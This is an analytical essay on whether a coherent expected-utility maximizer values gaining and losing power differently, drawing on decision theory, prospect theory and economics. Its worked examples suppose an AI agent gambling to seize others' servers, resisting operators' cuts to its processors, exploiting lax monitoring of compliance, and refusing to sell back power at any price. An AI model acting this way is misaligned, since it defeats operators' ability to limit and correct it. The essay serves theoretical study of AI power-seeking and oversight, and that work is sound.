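# Can a coherent expected-utility maximizer treat gaining and losing power differently?

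## Expected utility, power, and what counts as a gain or a loss

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what will result. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. People who study the risks of advanced AI often model AI systems this way, and many of them expect such agents to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Whether an expected-utility maximizer must care about gaining power exactly as much as it cares about not losing it depends a good deal on what "gaining" and "losing" mean.

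Suppose an AI agent runs on 100 processors. It has found a way to get 50 more, and a way to stop its operators from carrying out a plan to take 50 away. The first would decide whether it has 100 or 150 processors, and the second whether it has 50 or 100. Many people would guess that the agent will try harder to stop the cut, because people tend to behave that way. A fairer test of whether it treats gains and losses differently would use the same two outcomes both times. The agent would start at 100 with a chance of rising to 150 and, on another occasion, start at 150 and face a cut to 100. Either way it ends with 100 or 150 processors, and only the starting point differs.

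The answer matters to anyone who has to limit what an AI system can do. Operators can withhold money, permissions and hardware, or grant them and take them back later. If a system resists losing resources more than being refused them, it is safer to start with few and add more slowly than to grant many and rely on taking them back when trouble appears. If it doesn't, starting small adds less safety than it seems to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) links power-seeking directly to loss of control on the grounds that a developer's control reduces an agent's power, so an agent that wants power would gain something by escaping that control.

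Some researchers who test for such behaviour already score self-preservation and acquisition separately. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark that makes language models the administrators of a sandboxed Linux system, includes both among its five dimensions. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which studies communities of AI agents, classifies the pursuit of control or surplus as power-seeking and the avoidance of imminent harm as self-preservation. This distinction differs from the one between gains and losses, because an agent that attacks another for the minimum it needs to survive is acquiring something, yet the attack counts as self-preservation. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) lists both the desire for more skills, wealth and power and the willingness to stand one's ground as dangerous traits. None of these categories separates cases that have the same end result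 and differ only in where the agent started.

### Lotteries, utilities and the axioms

An agent rarely picks an outcome outright. It picks an action, and the action may lead to several outcomes with different probabilities. Decision theorists call such a list of outcomes and probabilities a lottery. If lottery L gives outcome o₁ the probability p₁, outcome o₂ the probability p₂ and so on, and u(o) is the utility of an outcome, then the expected utility of the lottery is

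EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Suppose an agent assigns utility 1 to finishing its task, 0.6 to finishing half of it and 0 to being shut down. A bold plan that finishes the task with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends in shutdown has expected utility 0.7. A cautious plan that is certain to finish half the task has expected utility 0.6. The agent takes the bold plan but would switch to the cautious one if the chance of shutdown rose above 40 percent.

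These numbers summarize the agent's preferences and need not stand for pleasure or anything else it feels. They exist whenever the preferences meet certain conditions. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* works with four. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. Continuity rules out infinite differences in value by requiring that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four conditions is coherent, and it behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility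 function.

The axioms don't specify what the agent should want, so a coherent agent may care about human welfare or about paperclips. They also leave open what an outcome includes. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, which could in principle include how the agent got there. From here on, "final state" means the situation in which a course of action ends, described without reference to where the agent started. An agent with 100 processors that used to have 150 is in the same final state as one that never had more than 100, provided everything else about their situations is the same. Gustafsson limits how finely outcomes may be divided, because otherwise any sequence of choices could pass as rational once its outcomes were redescribed to remove the inconsistency.

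Whether real AI systems meet the axioms is a separate question. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that they do in order to begin developing a theory of power, and he calls this assumption substantive. A common defence is that agents that violate the axioms suffer sure losses, so optimization will eliminate them, but Tarsney is sceptical of this argument.

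### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney's model represents an agent's situation as a decision tree in which some forks are the agent's choices, others are chance events, and every branch ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at each of its own forks. Each strategy produces one lottery over final outcomes, and the agent's power is the width of the set of lotteries it can bring about. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes, regardless of what it wants.

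"Wider" can mean several things. In the simplest sense, inclusion, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Computer permissions often work roughly this way. An agent with read and write access to a database can do whatever it could do with read access alone, since it can leave the write permission unused. Tarsney's own example is survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that follows from its doing nothing, and with a little idealization a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing.

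Interiority is a stronger condition. The wider set must extend beyond the narrower one in every direction, so that whatever the agent wants, it can now get somewhat more of it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might have this effect. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. With few processors, the agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 0.4, leaving 0.3 for each of the others. With many processors, it can raise any one to 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. If its utilities for the three outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, its maximum expected utility is 0.55 with few processors and 0.70 with many. Having many processors would still be better under any other utilities, unless the agent were indifferent among all three outcomes.

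Tarsney then asks what an agent would choose if nobody knew its goals. He models this ignorance with a random utility function, drawn so that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent is practically certain to care about something. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that is more powerful by inclusion. It may not, because the extra lotteries may be of no use to it. For example, if one position yields only outcome A and another offers a choice of A or B, the half of random agents that prefer B will strictly prefer the second position. The half that prefer A will be indifferent, and if they toss a coin, three in four of all agents will take the second position. If one position is more powerful by interiority, a random agent chooses it with probability 1.

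These results are close to trivial, and Tarsney quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's complaint that some definitions of power already imply that power is useful. Tarsney replies in part that the results also show how an agent who strictly prefers the more powerful position will give something up or take some risk to reach it. For example, the agent with three outcomes above might have to choose between a safe option worth 0.55 and a gamble on one worth 0.70, where failure leaves it with its worst outcome. It should take the gamble as long as the chance of failure is below about 21 percent.

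These results are limited because many positions cannot be ranked by power at all. Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority seldom hold exactly. Tarsney proves that no better measure of power would rank every pair of positions. In the three-outcome example, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely, while another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that assigns utility 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that assigns utility 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the others prefers the second, which gives it 3/5 rather than 1/2. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goals. This matters less when the agent can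 gain absolute or near-absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome suits nearly every utility function. In a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things the agent wants, Tarsney thinks the convergence results may predict rather little.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the fact that power would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. He could use more money, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. This seems right, and it bears on how far an agent will go for power, but it leaves open whether the agent will go further to keep power than to get it. Tarsney's model is more informative on that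 question, because its maximizer chooses from a fixed ranking of the positions ahead of it, and its own past choices play no part.

### Reference points, loss aversion and money pumps

Human beings do not seem to choose from such a fixed ranking. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed a model of risky choice that attaches value to gains and losses rather than to final assets. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) observed that people normally think of fairly small outcomes as gains, losses, or no change, rather than as states of wealth. People count gains and losses from a reference point, which is often what they have now but might also be what they expected to have. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain between the same two states, so that falling from 150 processors to 100 counts for more than rising from 100 to 150. The formal theory allows more than one way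 to build loss aversion into an agent, and not all of them keep the agent coherent.

The usual objection to incoherent preferences is that someone can exploit an agent who has them. In a money pump, the agent accepts each trade in a series and ends up with less than it could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's example, a professor prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. The dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges $20 each time. After three swaps the professor has contract A again and is $60 poorer. An agent that looks ahead can avoid this pump, but Gustafsson constructs others that it can't avoid. He concludes that money pumps make a compelling case that rationality requires completeness, transitivity and independence, and a slightly weaker case that it requires continuity.

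### Three senses of "differently"

An agent might treat gains and losses of power differently by choosing differently between the same final states. For example, with 100 processors it won't work an hour to gain 50 more, but with 150 it will work an hour to prevent a cut to 100. In both cases it is choosing between 150 processors with an hour's work and 100 without, provided the work has the same side effects each time. An expected-utility maximizer whose utilities attach to final states cannot strictly prefer one of these states in the first case and the other in the second.

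An agent might pay at most 10 units of money for 50 extra processors but want at least 15 to part with them. It may seem to value the same processors differently as a gain and as a loss, but the two prices come from comparing different pairs of states. The buyer compares 100 processors and its present money with 150 processors and less money, while the seller compares 150 processors and its present money with 100 processors and more money. If each additional unit of money is worth a little less to the agent than the one before, it would ask more as a seller than it would pay as a buyer, even with no reference point in its preferences.

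The agent might also accept different risks for gains and losses, such as a 5 percent chance of shutdown to gain processors but a 20 percent chance to keep the ones it has. If the two gambles lead to the same final states with the same probabilities, and so do their alternatives, this difference is again a reversal of choice, which a coherent maximizer of the kind just described cannot show. But for the agent with 100 processors, the alternatives differ, because doing nothing leaves it with 100 when an increase is on offer and with 50 when a cut is coming. A coherent agent may well run a larger risk to avoid dropping to 50, and an observer who saw only the two risks it accepted could easily mistake it for loss-averse.

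## Why the same final states give the same choice

Take an agent that has a units of power and could rise to a higher level, b. On another occasion the same agent has b units and will fall to a unless it does something about it. Let u(a) and u(b) be the utilities of ending up at each level, and let acting cost the agent something worth c units of utility, such as effort or a delay to its other work. If it acts, it ends with b and has paid the cost. If it does nothing, it ends with a. Acting is worthwhile when

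u(b) − c > u(a), or equivalently c < u(b) − u(a).

The condition is the same on both occasions because it does not depend on which level the agent held beforehand. The agent will give up at most u(b) − u(a) in utility to rise from a to b, and at most the same amount to avoid falling from b to a.

The same holds for prices in money. If the extra power is worth 1 unit of utility to the agent and each unit of money is worth 0.1, the agent will pay up to 10 units of money to get the power and up to 10 to keep it. An agent that pays to prevent a cut ends up with the power and less money, as a buyer does, so the price for keeping power is a buying price, not a selling price.

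The agent may also have to take a risk. Suppose its attempt fails with probability q, and failure leaves it in some worse state z. It should make the attempt when

(1 − q)u(b) + q·u(z) > u(a),

which means that q must be smaller than

[u(b) − u(a)] / [u(b) − u(z)].

The starting level again does not appear in the formula, so the agent accepts the same chance of failure whether it is trying to gain the power or keep it.

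The argument still holds if the agent wants power only for what it can do with it, as agents usually do. In that case, u(a) can stand for the expected utility of the best strategy available from position a, which is how Tarsney values positions in his decision trees. The argument uses only the agent's own utilities for the positions in question, so it doesn't require a general measure of power.

### An example with 9, 4 and 0 units

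Let utility be the square root of power, so that 0, 4 and 9 units of power have utilities of 0, 2 and 3. An agent with 4 units can keep them or gamble for 9, perhaps by taking over someone else's servers. The gamble fails with probability q, in which case the agent's operators take all its power. The expected utility of gambling is 3(1 − q), and the utility of not gambling is 2, so the agent should gamble if q is below 1/3.

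Now the agent has 9 units, and its operators announce a cut to 4. It can accept the cut or resist, but if resistance fails, which has probability q, it ends with nothing. Resisting has an expected utility of 3 − 3q and accepting has a utility of 2, so it should resist if q is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3, it is indifferent in both this case and the previous one.

| What happens | Agent that starts with 4 | Agent that starts with 9 |
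|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | Ends with 4 (no change) | Ends with 4 (down 5) |
| It acts and succeeds | Ends with 9 (up 5) | Ends with 9 (no change) |
| It acts and fails | Ends with 0 (down 4) | Ends with 0 (down 9) |

In every row, the agent ends at the same level whether it starts with 4 or 9, so an agent that cares only about final levels has no reason to choose differently. The changes in brackets make the two choices look different. Starting with 4, the agent chooses between keeping what it has and risking it for more. Starting with 9, it chooses between a certain loss of 5 and a gamble that loses either nothing or everything.

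The agent in this example is fairly cautious. At the threshold, it is indifferent between a certain 4 units and a gamble that gives it 6 on average. This caution comes from the square-root function, in which each further unit adds less utility than the last. The agent is equally cautious from either starting point. If utility were equal to the number of units, the threshold would rise to 5/9 on both occasions. If utility were still the square root of power but failure had a utility of −17, perhaps because the operators would then also undo the agent's past work, the threshold would fall to 1/20 on both.

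### Why the starting point drops out

The two columns of the table contain the same decision. In *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem* (2005), the economist Peter Wakker writes a person's final wealth as initial wealth plus an outcome, where the outcome is a change. If we add some amount to initial wealth and subtract it from every outcome of every option, final wealth stays the same, so an expected-utility maximizer's preferences do too. The agent with 4 units faces changes of 0, +5 and −4. If we add 5 to its starting level and subtract 5 from each change, it has 9 units and faces changes of −5, 0 and −9, which are the figures in the other column.

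Counting losses as negative and gains as positive doesn't alter any choice, because utility has no natural zero at the agent's present position. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, utilities are fixed only after someone has chosen a starting point and a unit for the scale, much as with temperature. We can therefore put the zero wherever the agent happens to be. For the agent with 4 units, we subtract 2 from every utility. Staying put is then worth 0, success +1 and failure −2, so the gamble is worth taking when (1 − q) − 2q is above 0, which again requires q to be below 1/3. For the agent with 9 units, we subtract 3. Success is then worth 0, the cut −1 and failure −3, so resistance is worthwhile when −3q is above −1, which also requires q to be below 1/3.

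The thresholds follow from the utility function, and decision theorists also use such thresholds to work out what the utility function is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. By the same method, 4 units of power lie two thirds of the way up the scale from 0 to 9, because the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 2/3 chance of success. If the agent accepted a failure chance of up to 1/3 to gain the power but up to 1/2 to keep it, then 4 units would lie two thirds of the way up the scale in the first case and halfway up in the second. No single utility function over final levels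 of power can fit both.

An agent's starting point includes its history as well as the amount of power it has. It may have worked for years to get its 9 units, but the maximizer in Tarsney's model ignores its past choices, so this history doesn't affect what it chooses. The same decision tree, in which the agent either settles for 4 units or gambles on 9 or 0, describes both an agent trying to gain power and one trying to keep it.

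Some defenders of resolute choice, the view that an agent may rationally stick to an earlier plan, deny that the past is irrelevant to what an agent should choose now. They reject the principle that Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. A resolute agent might have planned to defend its 9 units at any risk of failure below one half, and might carry out that plan even though an agent with 4 units and no such plan would accept a risk only up to one third. That would be a real difference between keeping and gaining. An expected-utility maximizer in the ordinary sense can't show this difference, because it chooses afresh at each point and doesn't follow a plan it no longer prefers.

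*Separability*, a chapter on how to simplify decisions, explains when an agent can safely ignore the past. It can do so if ranking its options by their futures gives the same order as ranking the whole worlds that contain those futures. The agent can usually ignore past effort and enjoyment, because they are the same whichever option it now picks. It can't ignore them if the past changes how much a future is worth, for instance if having 4 units bothers the agent more when it once had 9.

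### What the argument assumes

The symmetry rests on these assumptions:

- The agent's utility depends on final states alone.
- The costs of acting and the chances of success are equal on the two occasions, and failure leads to the same state.
- The default outcome, meaning what the agent gets if it does nothing, is the same.
- The agent has the same later choices and the same information.

If a coherent agent takes a larger risk to keep power than to gain it, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the sizes of the two risks don't show which one.

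Economists disagree about whether the first assumption is part of expected utility theory. In *The arguments of utility*, Lindsay (2013) describes a debate between those who define utility on final wealth and those who let it depend on initial wealth and income separately. He shows that models of the second kind can predict preference reversals from framing alone. Cox and Sadiraj counted utility of income as part of expected utility theory, but Wakker replied that it belongs to prospect theory and is a major break from expected utility. This dispute is partly about what to call the theory. For gains and losses of power, it is more useful to ask whether the reference point moves.

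Suppose that the square-root agent counts every loss of utility double and always measures losses from 4 units, even when it holds 9. Ending with 9, 4 or 0 units is then worth +1, 0 or −4, and the agent accepts a failure chance of up to 1/5 whether it starts with 4 units or 9. Now suppose that it measures losses from whatever it holds at the time. Starting with 4, it still accepts up to 1/5. Starting with 9, it values the same three results at 0, −2 and −6, and accepts up to 1/3. The moving reference point makes the agent value the same final states differently depending on where it starts. A fixed reference point only changes the shape of the utility function, which is why Wakker finds that the classical results still hold as long as the reference point doesn't move.

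An outcome could also include the agent's history, but *Money-Pump Arguments* counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Whether 4 units after a cut differs from 4 units all along therefore depends on whether an agent can reasonably care about having lost something. The axioms don't settle that question, because it is about values.

The assumption about costs and chances is the one most likely to mislead an observer, because an agent with equal thresholds may still respond very differently to possible gains and losses. Suppose an agent will accept a failure chance of up to 1/3 either to acquire more units or to resist a cut. Its operators watch hardware purchases closely, so an attempt to acquire 9 units fails 40 percent of the time, but they check less often whether it has complied with a cut, so resistance fails only 20 percent of the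 time. The agent will resist cuts and never try to acquire more. Anyone who counted attempts would conclude that it cares more about losses. The opposite can also happen. If an agent with 4 units is allowed to ask for more, and a refusal leaves it with 4, it should ask however poor its chances are.

When an agent could either gain or lose power from its current position, the two choices have different default outcomes, as they did for the agent with 100 processors. Suppose the agent with 4 units faces a cut to 1, and failed resistance would still leave it with nothing. Keeping its 4 units has a utility of 2 and accepting the cut has a utility of 1, so it should resist if the chance of failure is below 1/2. With the same utility function, it should gamble for 9 units only if the chance of failure is below 1/3.

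The value of a position depends partly on the choices the agent will have later. An agent that declines to gamble for 9 units today may get a safer chance next month. If that prospect raises the value of staying at 4 units from 2 to 2.4, the agent will accept at most a 1/5 chance of failure to gain the power now. An agent that faces a permanent cut to 4 units, with no such chance ahead, will still accept up to a 1/3 chance of failure.

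Different information can also lead to different choices on the two occasions. An agent that has run on 9 units knows how useful they are, while an agent that has only ever had 4 may have to guess. Suppose the second agent thinks there is an even chance that having 9 would be no better for it than having 4. Its expected utility of success is then 2.5 instead of 3, and its threshold for gambling falls to 1/5. An agent that has used the extra units and found them valuable keeps its threshold of 1/3. Its higher threshold could easily be mistaken for attachment to what it has, though the two agents differ only in what they believe.

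All of these comparisons also assume that the same utility function applies on both occasions. Tarsney makes the standard assumption that an agent is certain its utilities will not change over time. This may not hold for AI systems, because developers may retrain a system between tests, and the system may be coherent in both tests while valuing power differently in each. For the same reason, we learn little about either system if one resists losing power more readily than another seeks to gain it.

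### Power that pays off over time

An agent benefits from power while it has it, so its utility may accumulate each year instead of depending only on its final level of power. The agent must then compare whole futures, but it still treats gaining and losing power alike if the futures differ in the same way in both cases.

Suppose an agent's utility each year is the square root of its power, and its total utility is the sum over all years. It has 4 units of power and expects to rise to 9 at the start of the fifth year. If the increase comes a year late, the agent spends the fifth year with 4 units instead of 9 and loses 3 − 2 = 1 unit of utility. Now suppose it has 9 units and expects to fall to 4 at the end of the fifth year. If the cut comes a year early, it also spends the fifth year with 4 units instead of 9 and loses 1 unit of utility. It should therefore be willing to give up as much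 to prevent the delay as to prevent the early cut.

By the start of that fifth year, the agent that began with 9 units has accumulated 12 units of utility, and the agent that began with 4 has accumulated 8. This difference doesn't affect what either should do next, because each agent's total is the same whether or not the delay or the early cut occurs, so it cancels when the agent compares its options.

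If the agent gives later years less weight, it does matter which year it loses. Suppose each year counts 10 percent less than the one before. The agent loses a full unit of utility if an increase is put off from the start of the first year to the start of the second, but only about 0.66 if a cut is brought forward from the end of the fifth year to the end of the fourth. This is because it cares more about the first year than about the fifth, though an observer might infer that it cares more about gains than about losses. For any given year, it would give up as much to avoid a delayed increase as to avoid an early cut.

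Duration can produce a much larger difference. Without discounting, the agent with 4 units gains 1 unit of utility from a one-year loan of 5 more. If it has 9 units and is cut to 4 for ten years, it loses 10 units of utility. If an experiment offered an AI system a temporary increase on one occasion and threatened it with a permanent cut on another, the system would put far more effort into resisting the cut than into getting the increase, even if it had no special concern about losses.

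Adding up the years also assumes that the value of one year doesn't depend on the others, which is false for some projects. If a project needs 9 units for five years in a row, a cut at the end of the fourth year wastes four years of work, while an agent whose increase comes a year late can start a year later and still finish. The delay and the early cut each take away one year with 9 units, but a coherent agent that cares about the project should give up more to prevent the early cut than to prevent the delay.

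## Diminishing value of additional power

With most resources, the more an agent already has, the less it gains from an additional unit. An AI system needs its first processors to run, but the thousandth may only help it finish some jobs slightly sooner. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. A utility function with this property is concave, meaning that its curve flattens as it rises.

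The agent from the earlier example has a concave utility function, the square root of its power. At 9 units of power, its utility is 3. Losing 5 units would reduce its utility by 1, while gaining 5 would increase it by only about 0.74. The agent should therefore work harder and take larger risks to prevent the loss than to secure the gain. If failure would leave it with no power, it would accept a failure chance of up to 1/3 to avoid falling to 4 units, but only up to about 1/5 to reach 14.

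This is consistent with the symmetry between gaining and losing, because the two choices involve different pairs of states. The threatened loss would take the agent's fifth to ninth units, and the possible gain would add its tenth to fourteenth. An agent facing a cut from 14 units to 9 stands to lose the same 0.74 that an agent rising from 9 to 14 stands to gain, and it accepts the same failure chance of about 20 percent. An agent that could rise from 4 units to 9 stands to gain 1.00.

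The same arithmetic applies when operators reduce an agent's power in equal steps. A cut from 14 units to 9 lowers the agent's utility by 0.74, and a further cut to 4 lowers it by 1.00, so the agent has more reason to resist the second cut than the first. A single cut from 14 to 4 would lower its utility by 1.74, the same as the two cuts combined.

A loss outweighs an equal gain by more when the change is large relative to what the agent already has. Suppose utility is the square root of power. For an agent with 9 units, losing 9 lowers utility about 2.4 times as much as gaining 9 raises it, while losing 1 lowers it only about 6 percent more than gaining 1 raises it. For an agent with 900 units, the difference between losing 5 and gaining 5 is only about 0.3 percent. So if a system with plenty of power fights much harder over a small loss than over an equally small gain, a smooth concave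 function is a poor explanation.

### Buying and selling prices

Diminishing marginal utility also explains why a coherent agent may ask more for a good than it would pay for it. Economists call these prices willingness to accept and willingness to pay. Suppose an agent's total utility is the square root of its power plus the square root of its money. With 4 units of power and 100 of money, it would pay up to 19 for 5 more units of power, because the extra power raises its utility by 1 and reducing its money to 81 lowers its utility by 1. With 9 units of power and 100 of money, it would want at least 21 to give up 5 units of power, because losing them lowers its utility by 1 and it needs 121 of money to make up for that.

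The gap arises because the seller starts out better off. It has 9 units of power and 100 of money, while the buyer has 4 units and the same amount of money. If we give the buyer 21 more in money, it will pay 21 for the additional power, because it then faces the seller's choice between 4 units of power with 121 of money and 9 units with 100. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2000) states the general rule that an agent's selling price equals the price it would pay if it lacked the good and had extra money equal to that selling price.

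In this example the two prices are close. Many economists long read standard theory as predicting that they always would be, as long as changes in income had little effect on what people would pay. Hanemann (1991) showed in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that standard theory allows any gap from zero to infinity. The gap grows with the ratio of the good's income elasticity of demand to its elasticity of substitution. The income elasticity is the percentage by which demand for the good rises when income rises by 1 percent, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily other goods can replace it.

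When a close substitute is available, the most an agent will pay for a resource and the least it will accept to give it up both stay near the market price. If the agent can rent equivalent processors elsewhere for 30, it won't pay more than 30 for the ones on offer. It also won't need more than 30 to give up its own, because it can use that money to replace them.

When some power has no substitute, a buyer can offer no more than it has, but nothing limits what a seller may ask. Suppose m units of money have a utility of m/(m + 100), so that 100 units have a utility of 0.5 and no amount has a utility above 1. If the power adds 0.25 to utility, an agent with 100 units will pay up to about 67 for it, but if the agent already has the power and 100 units, it will not sell the power for less than 200. If the power adds 0.5, the agent will pay all its money to get it but will not sell it for any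 finite sum. This agent is coherent, and it might refuse every offer from operators trying to buy back its only means of doing something important, even though it never had more than 100 units to spend on getting it.

*Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994) tested Hanemann's idea with 142 students at Iowa State University. Some students bid to swap a small piece of candy for a brand-name bar, and others named the price at which they would swap the bar for the small piece. In the first of five rounds, buyers offered 40 cents on average and sellers asked for 51. By the third round the averages were 40 and 39 cents, close to the difference in shop prices. The same students then bought or sold something with no close substitute on the market, the right to eat food that had passed strict tests for germs instead of ordinary food.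 Here the gap between buyers and sellers mostly persisted over twenty rounds, even after the students learned the risks. In the last rounds of the sessions on *Salmonella*, for instance, buyers offered 55 cents on average and sellers asked for $1.62.

The result fits Hanemann's account in direction, but Horowitz and McConnell give a strong reason to doubt that it fits in size. Since the selling price is what a richer buyer would pay, a large gap requires the buying price to rise steeply with income. The fraction of each extra dollar that a person would add to the buying price is approximately

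1 − (buying price / selling price).

For the square-root agent, this comes to about 0.1, which is reasonable for something that costs a fifth of the agent's money. For a coffee mug whose selling price is three times its buying price, it comes to 0.67, so someone who won $100 would be willing to spend $67 of it on the mug. The *Salmonella* prices imply a similar figure for a safer lunch.

Across 45 studies, Horowitz and McConnell found that selling prices averaged about seven times buying prices. The ratio was highest for health, safety and public goods and lowest for forms of money such as lotteries, as we'd expect if substitutes mattered. But the average ratio implied that people would spend 86 percent of any extra income on whatever the experimenter was offering, while studies that measured the effect of income directly found it to be tiny. Hanemann seems to be right about what a coherent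 agent could do, but his account doesn't explain most of what people do. Many economists attribute the rest to loss aversion.

This gives a way to test an AI system whose buying and selling prices are very different. Suppose it will pay 10 for some computing time but asks 30 to give up the same time. It may still be coherent, but if it is, raising its budget by 30 should raise its buying price to 30. If the buying price hardly moves, no utility function over final amounts of money and computing time explains both prices.

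### Rabin's calibration theorem

Economists also used concave utility to explain why people turn down small gambles that favour them, such as an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation implies people would also turn down larger gambles that hardly anyone would refuse. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) gives one of his examples. If a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 whenever its wealth is below $300,000, then at any wealth below $290,000 it must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million.

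Wakker explains what refusing the $10 and $11 gamble implies. An agent that refuses it must value the next $11 less than the last $10, so the next $11 are worth, per dollar, less than 10/11 as much as the last $10. With concave utility, the dollar at the top of this $21 range is worth no more than the average of the upper $11, and the dollar at the bottom is worth at least the average of the lower $10. An extra dollar at the top is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as one at the bottom.

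If the agent refuses the gamble at every level of wealth, the same fall in the value of an extra dollar repeats with every $21 gained. After a gain of $2,100 it has happened a hundred times, and an extra dollar is worth at most 0.007 percent of its starting value. The first $21 gained is worth at most 21 times that starting value, and each further $21 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before, so all possible gains together are worth at most 231 times the starting value. Each further $21 lost takes away at least 1.1 times as much value as the one before, so a loss of $168, or eight steps, takes away at least 240 times the starting value. The agent would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $168 or winning any sum, however large.

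The argument applies only if the refusals extend over a wide range of wealth. The square-root agent refuses an even chance of losing 10 units or gaining 11 only if it has about 55 units or fewer. With more than that, its utility curve is straight enough over the range of the gamble that the larger possible gain outweighs the possible loss. Its caution over small stakes therefore never leads to absurd caution over large ones.

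A utility function with a kink can also make a system cautious about small stakes near one level of resources. Suppose a system needs 100 processors to keep up with its work, so each processor short of 100 lowers its utility by 2 units and each one above 100 adds only 1. At exactly 100, it refuses an even chance of losing 10 processors or gaining 11, since it would lose 20 units of utility or gain 11. But it refuses this gamble only when it has between 91 and 109 processors. A tester who offered the gamble only at 100 might think the system was loss-averse in general, but repeating the test at 150 would show that it accepts the gamble there.

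Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarizes the main reply to Rabin, in which Cox and Sadiraj argued that his theorem is a problem for expected utility of wealth but not for expected utility of income. If utility depends on the change in wealth, a person's refusals of the small gamble at $50,000 and at $200,000 both depend on the same small part of the utility curve, around a change of zero. We then can't infer from the refusals how the curve bends further out, and the person may accept the gamble for $12 million.

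This reply gives up the assumption that only final states matter, so Wakker regards it as a break from expected utility. He also defends the premise that people refuse small favourable gambles at many levels of wealth. He notes that experimenters find most people refusing them in samples that include all common levels of wealth, and that a range of $5,000 is enough for the argument. An agent that cares only about final levels of power can't use Cox and Sadiraj's reply. If it refuses small favourable gambles at many levels of power, it must also refuse enormously favourable large ones.

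Abandoning expected utility doesn't necessarily help either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to many alternative theories. Mu and colleagues reach a more general result by considering the other risks an agent faces. If the agent's wealth already fluctuates enough for unrelated reasons, accepting a small favourable gamble raises, or at least doesn't lower, its chance of ending above any given level of wealth. An agent that prefers more wealth to less should then accept, whatever the shape of its utility function. For the $10 and $11 gamble, fluctuations with a standard deviation of $200 are enough if they follow one common bell-shaped distribution.

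People often fall short of this standard. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of clients of an American bank, with median wealth above $10 million, in which 71 percent turned down a hypothetical gamble with an even chance of losing $500 or winning $550. They conclude that such people must be judging the gamble separately from the rest of their finances. An AI system whose computing supply varies a lot from day to day would likewise have little coherent reason to turn down small, favourable gambles with its processors.

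### Thresholds, modest goals and decisive control

Each extra unit of power is worth a little less than the last for some goals, but not all. The table shows how much utility an agent with each goal would lose or gain if its power fell or rose by 5 units. Utility units aren't comparable between goals.

| Goal | Present power | Losing 5 costs | Gaining 5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit is worth 1 (linear) | Any level from 5 up | 5 | 5 |
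| Needs at least 8 units, worth 1 in all (threshold) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Each unit is worth 1 up to 10, then nothing (modest) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of success is 0.05, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.95 at 5, 10, 15 and 20 units (decisive control) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| | 15 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

An agent with a linear goal gives equal gains and losses of power equal weight, however much power it has. For example, it might want as many paperclips as possible and make the same number with each machine. It accepts every gamble that increases its power on average, including the gamble between losing $10 and gaining $11, as long as it can cover the loss. If such an agent resists a cut in power more strongly than it pursues an equal increase, the reason is the resources required, the risks or some other feature of the situation.

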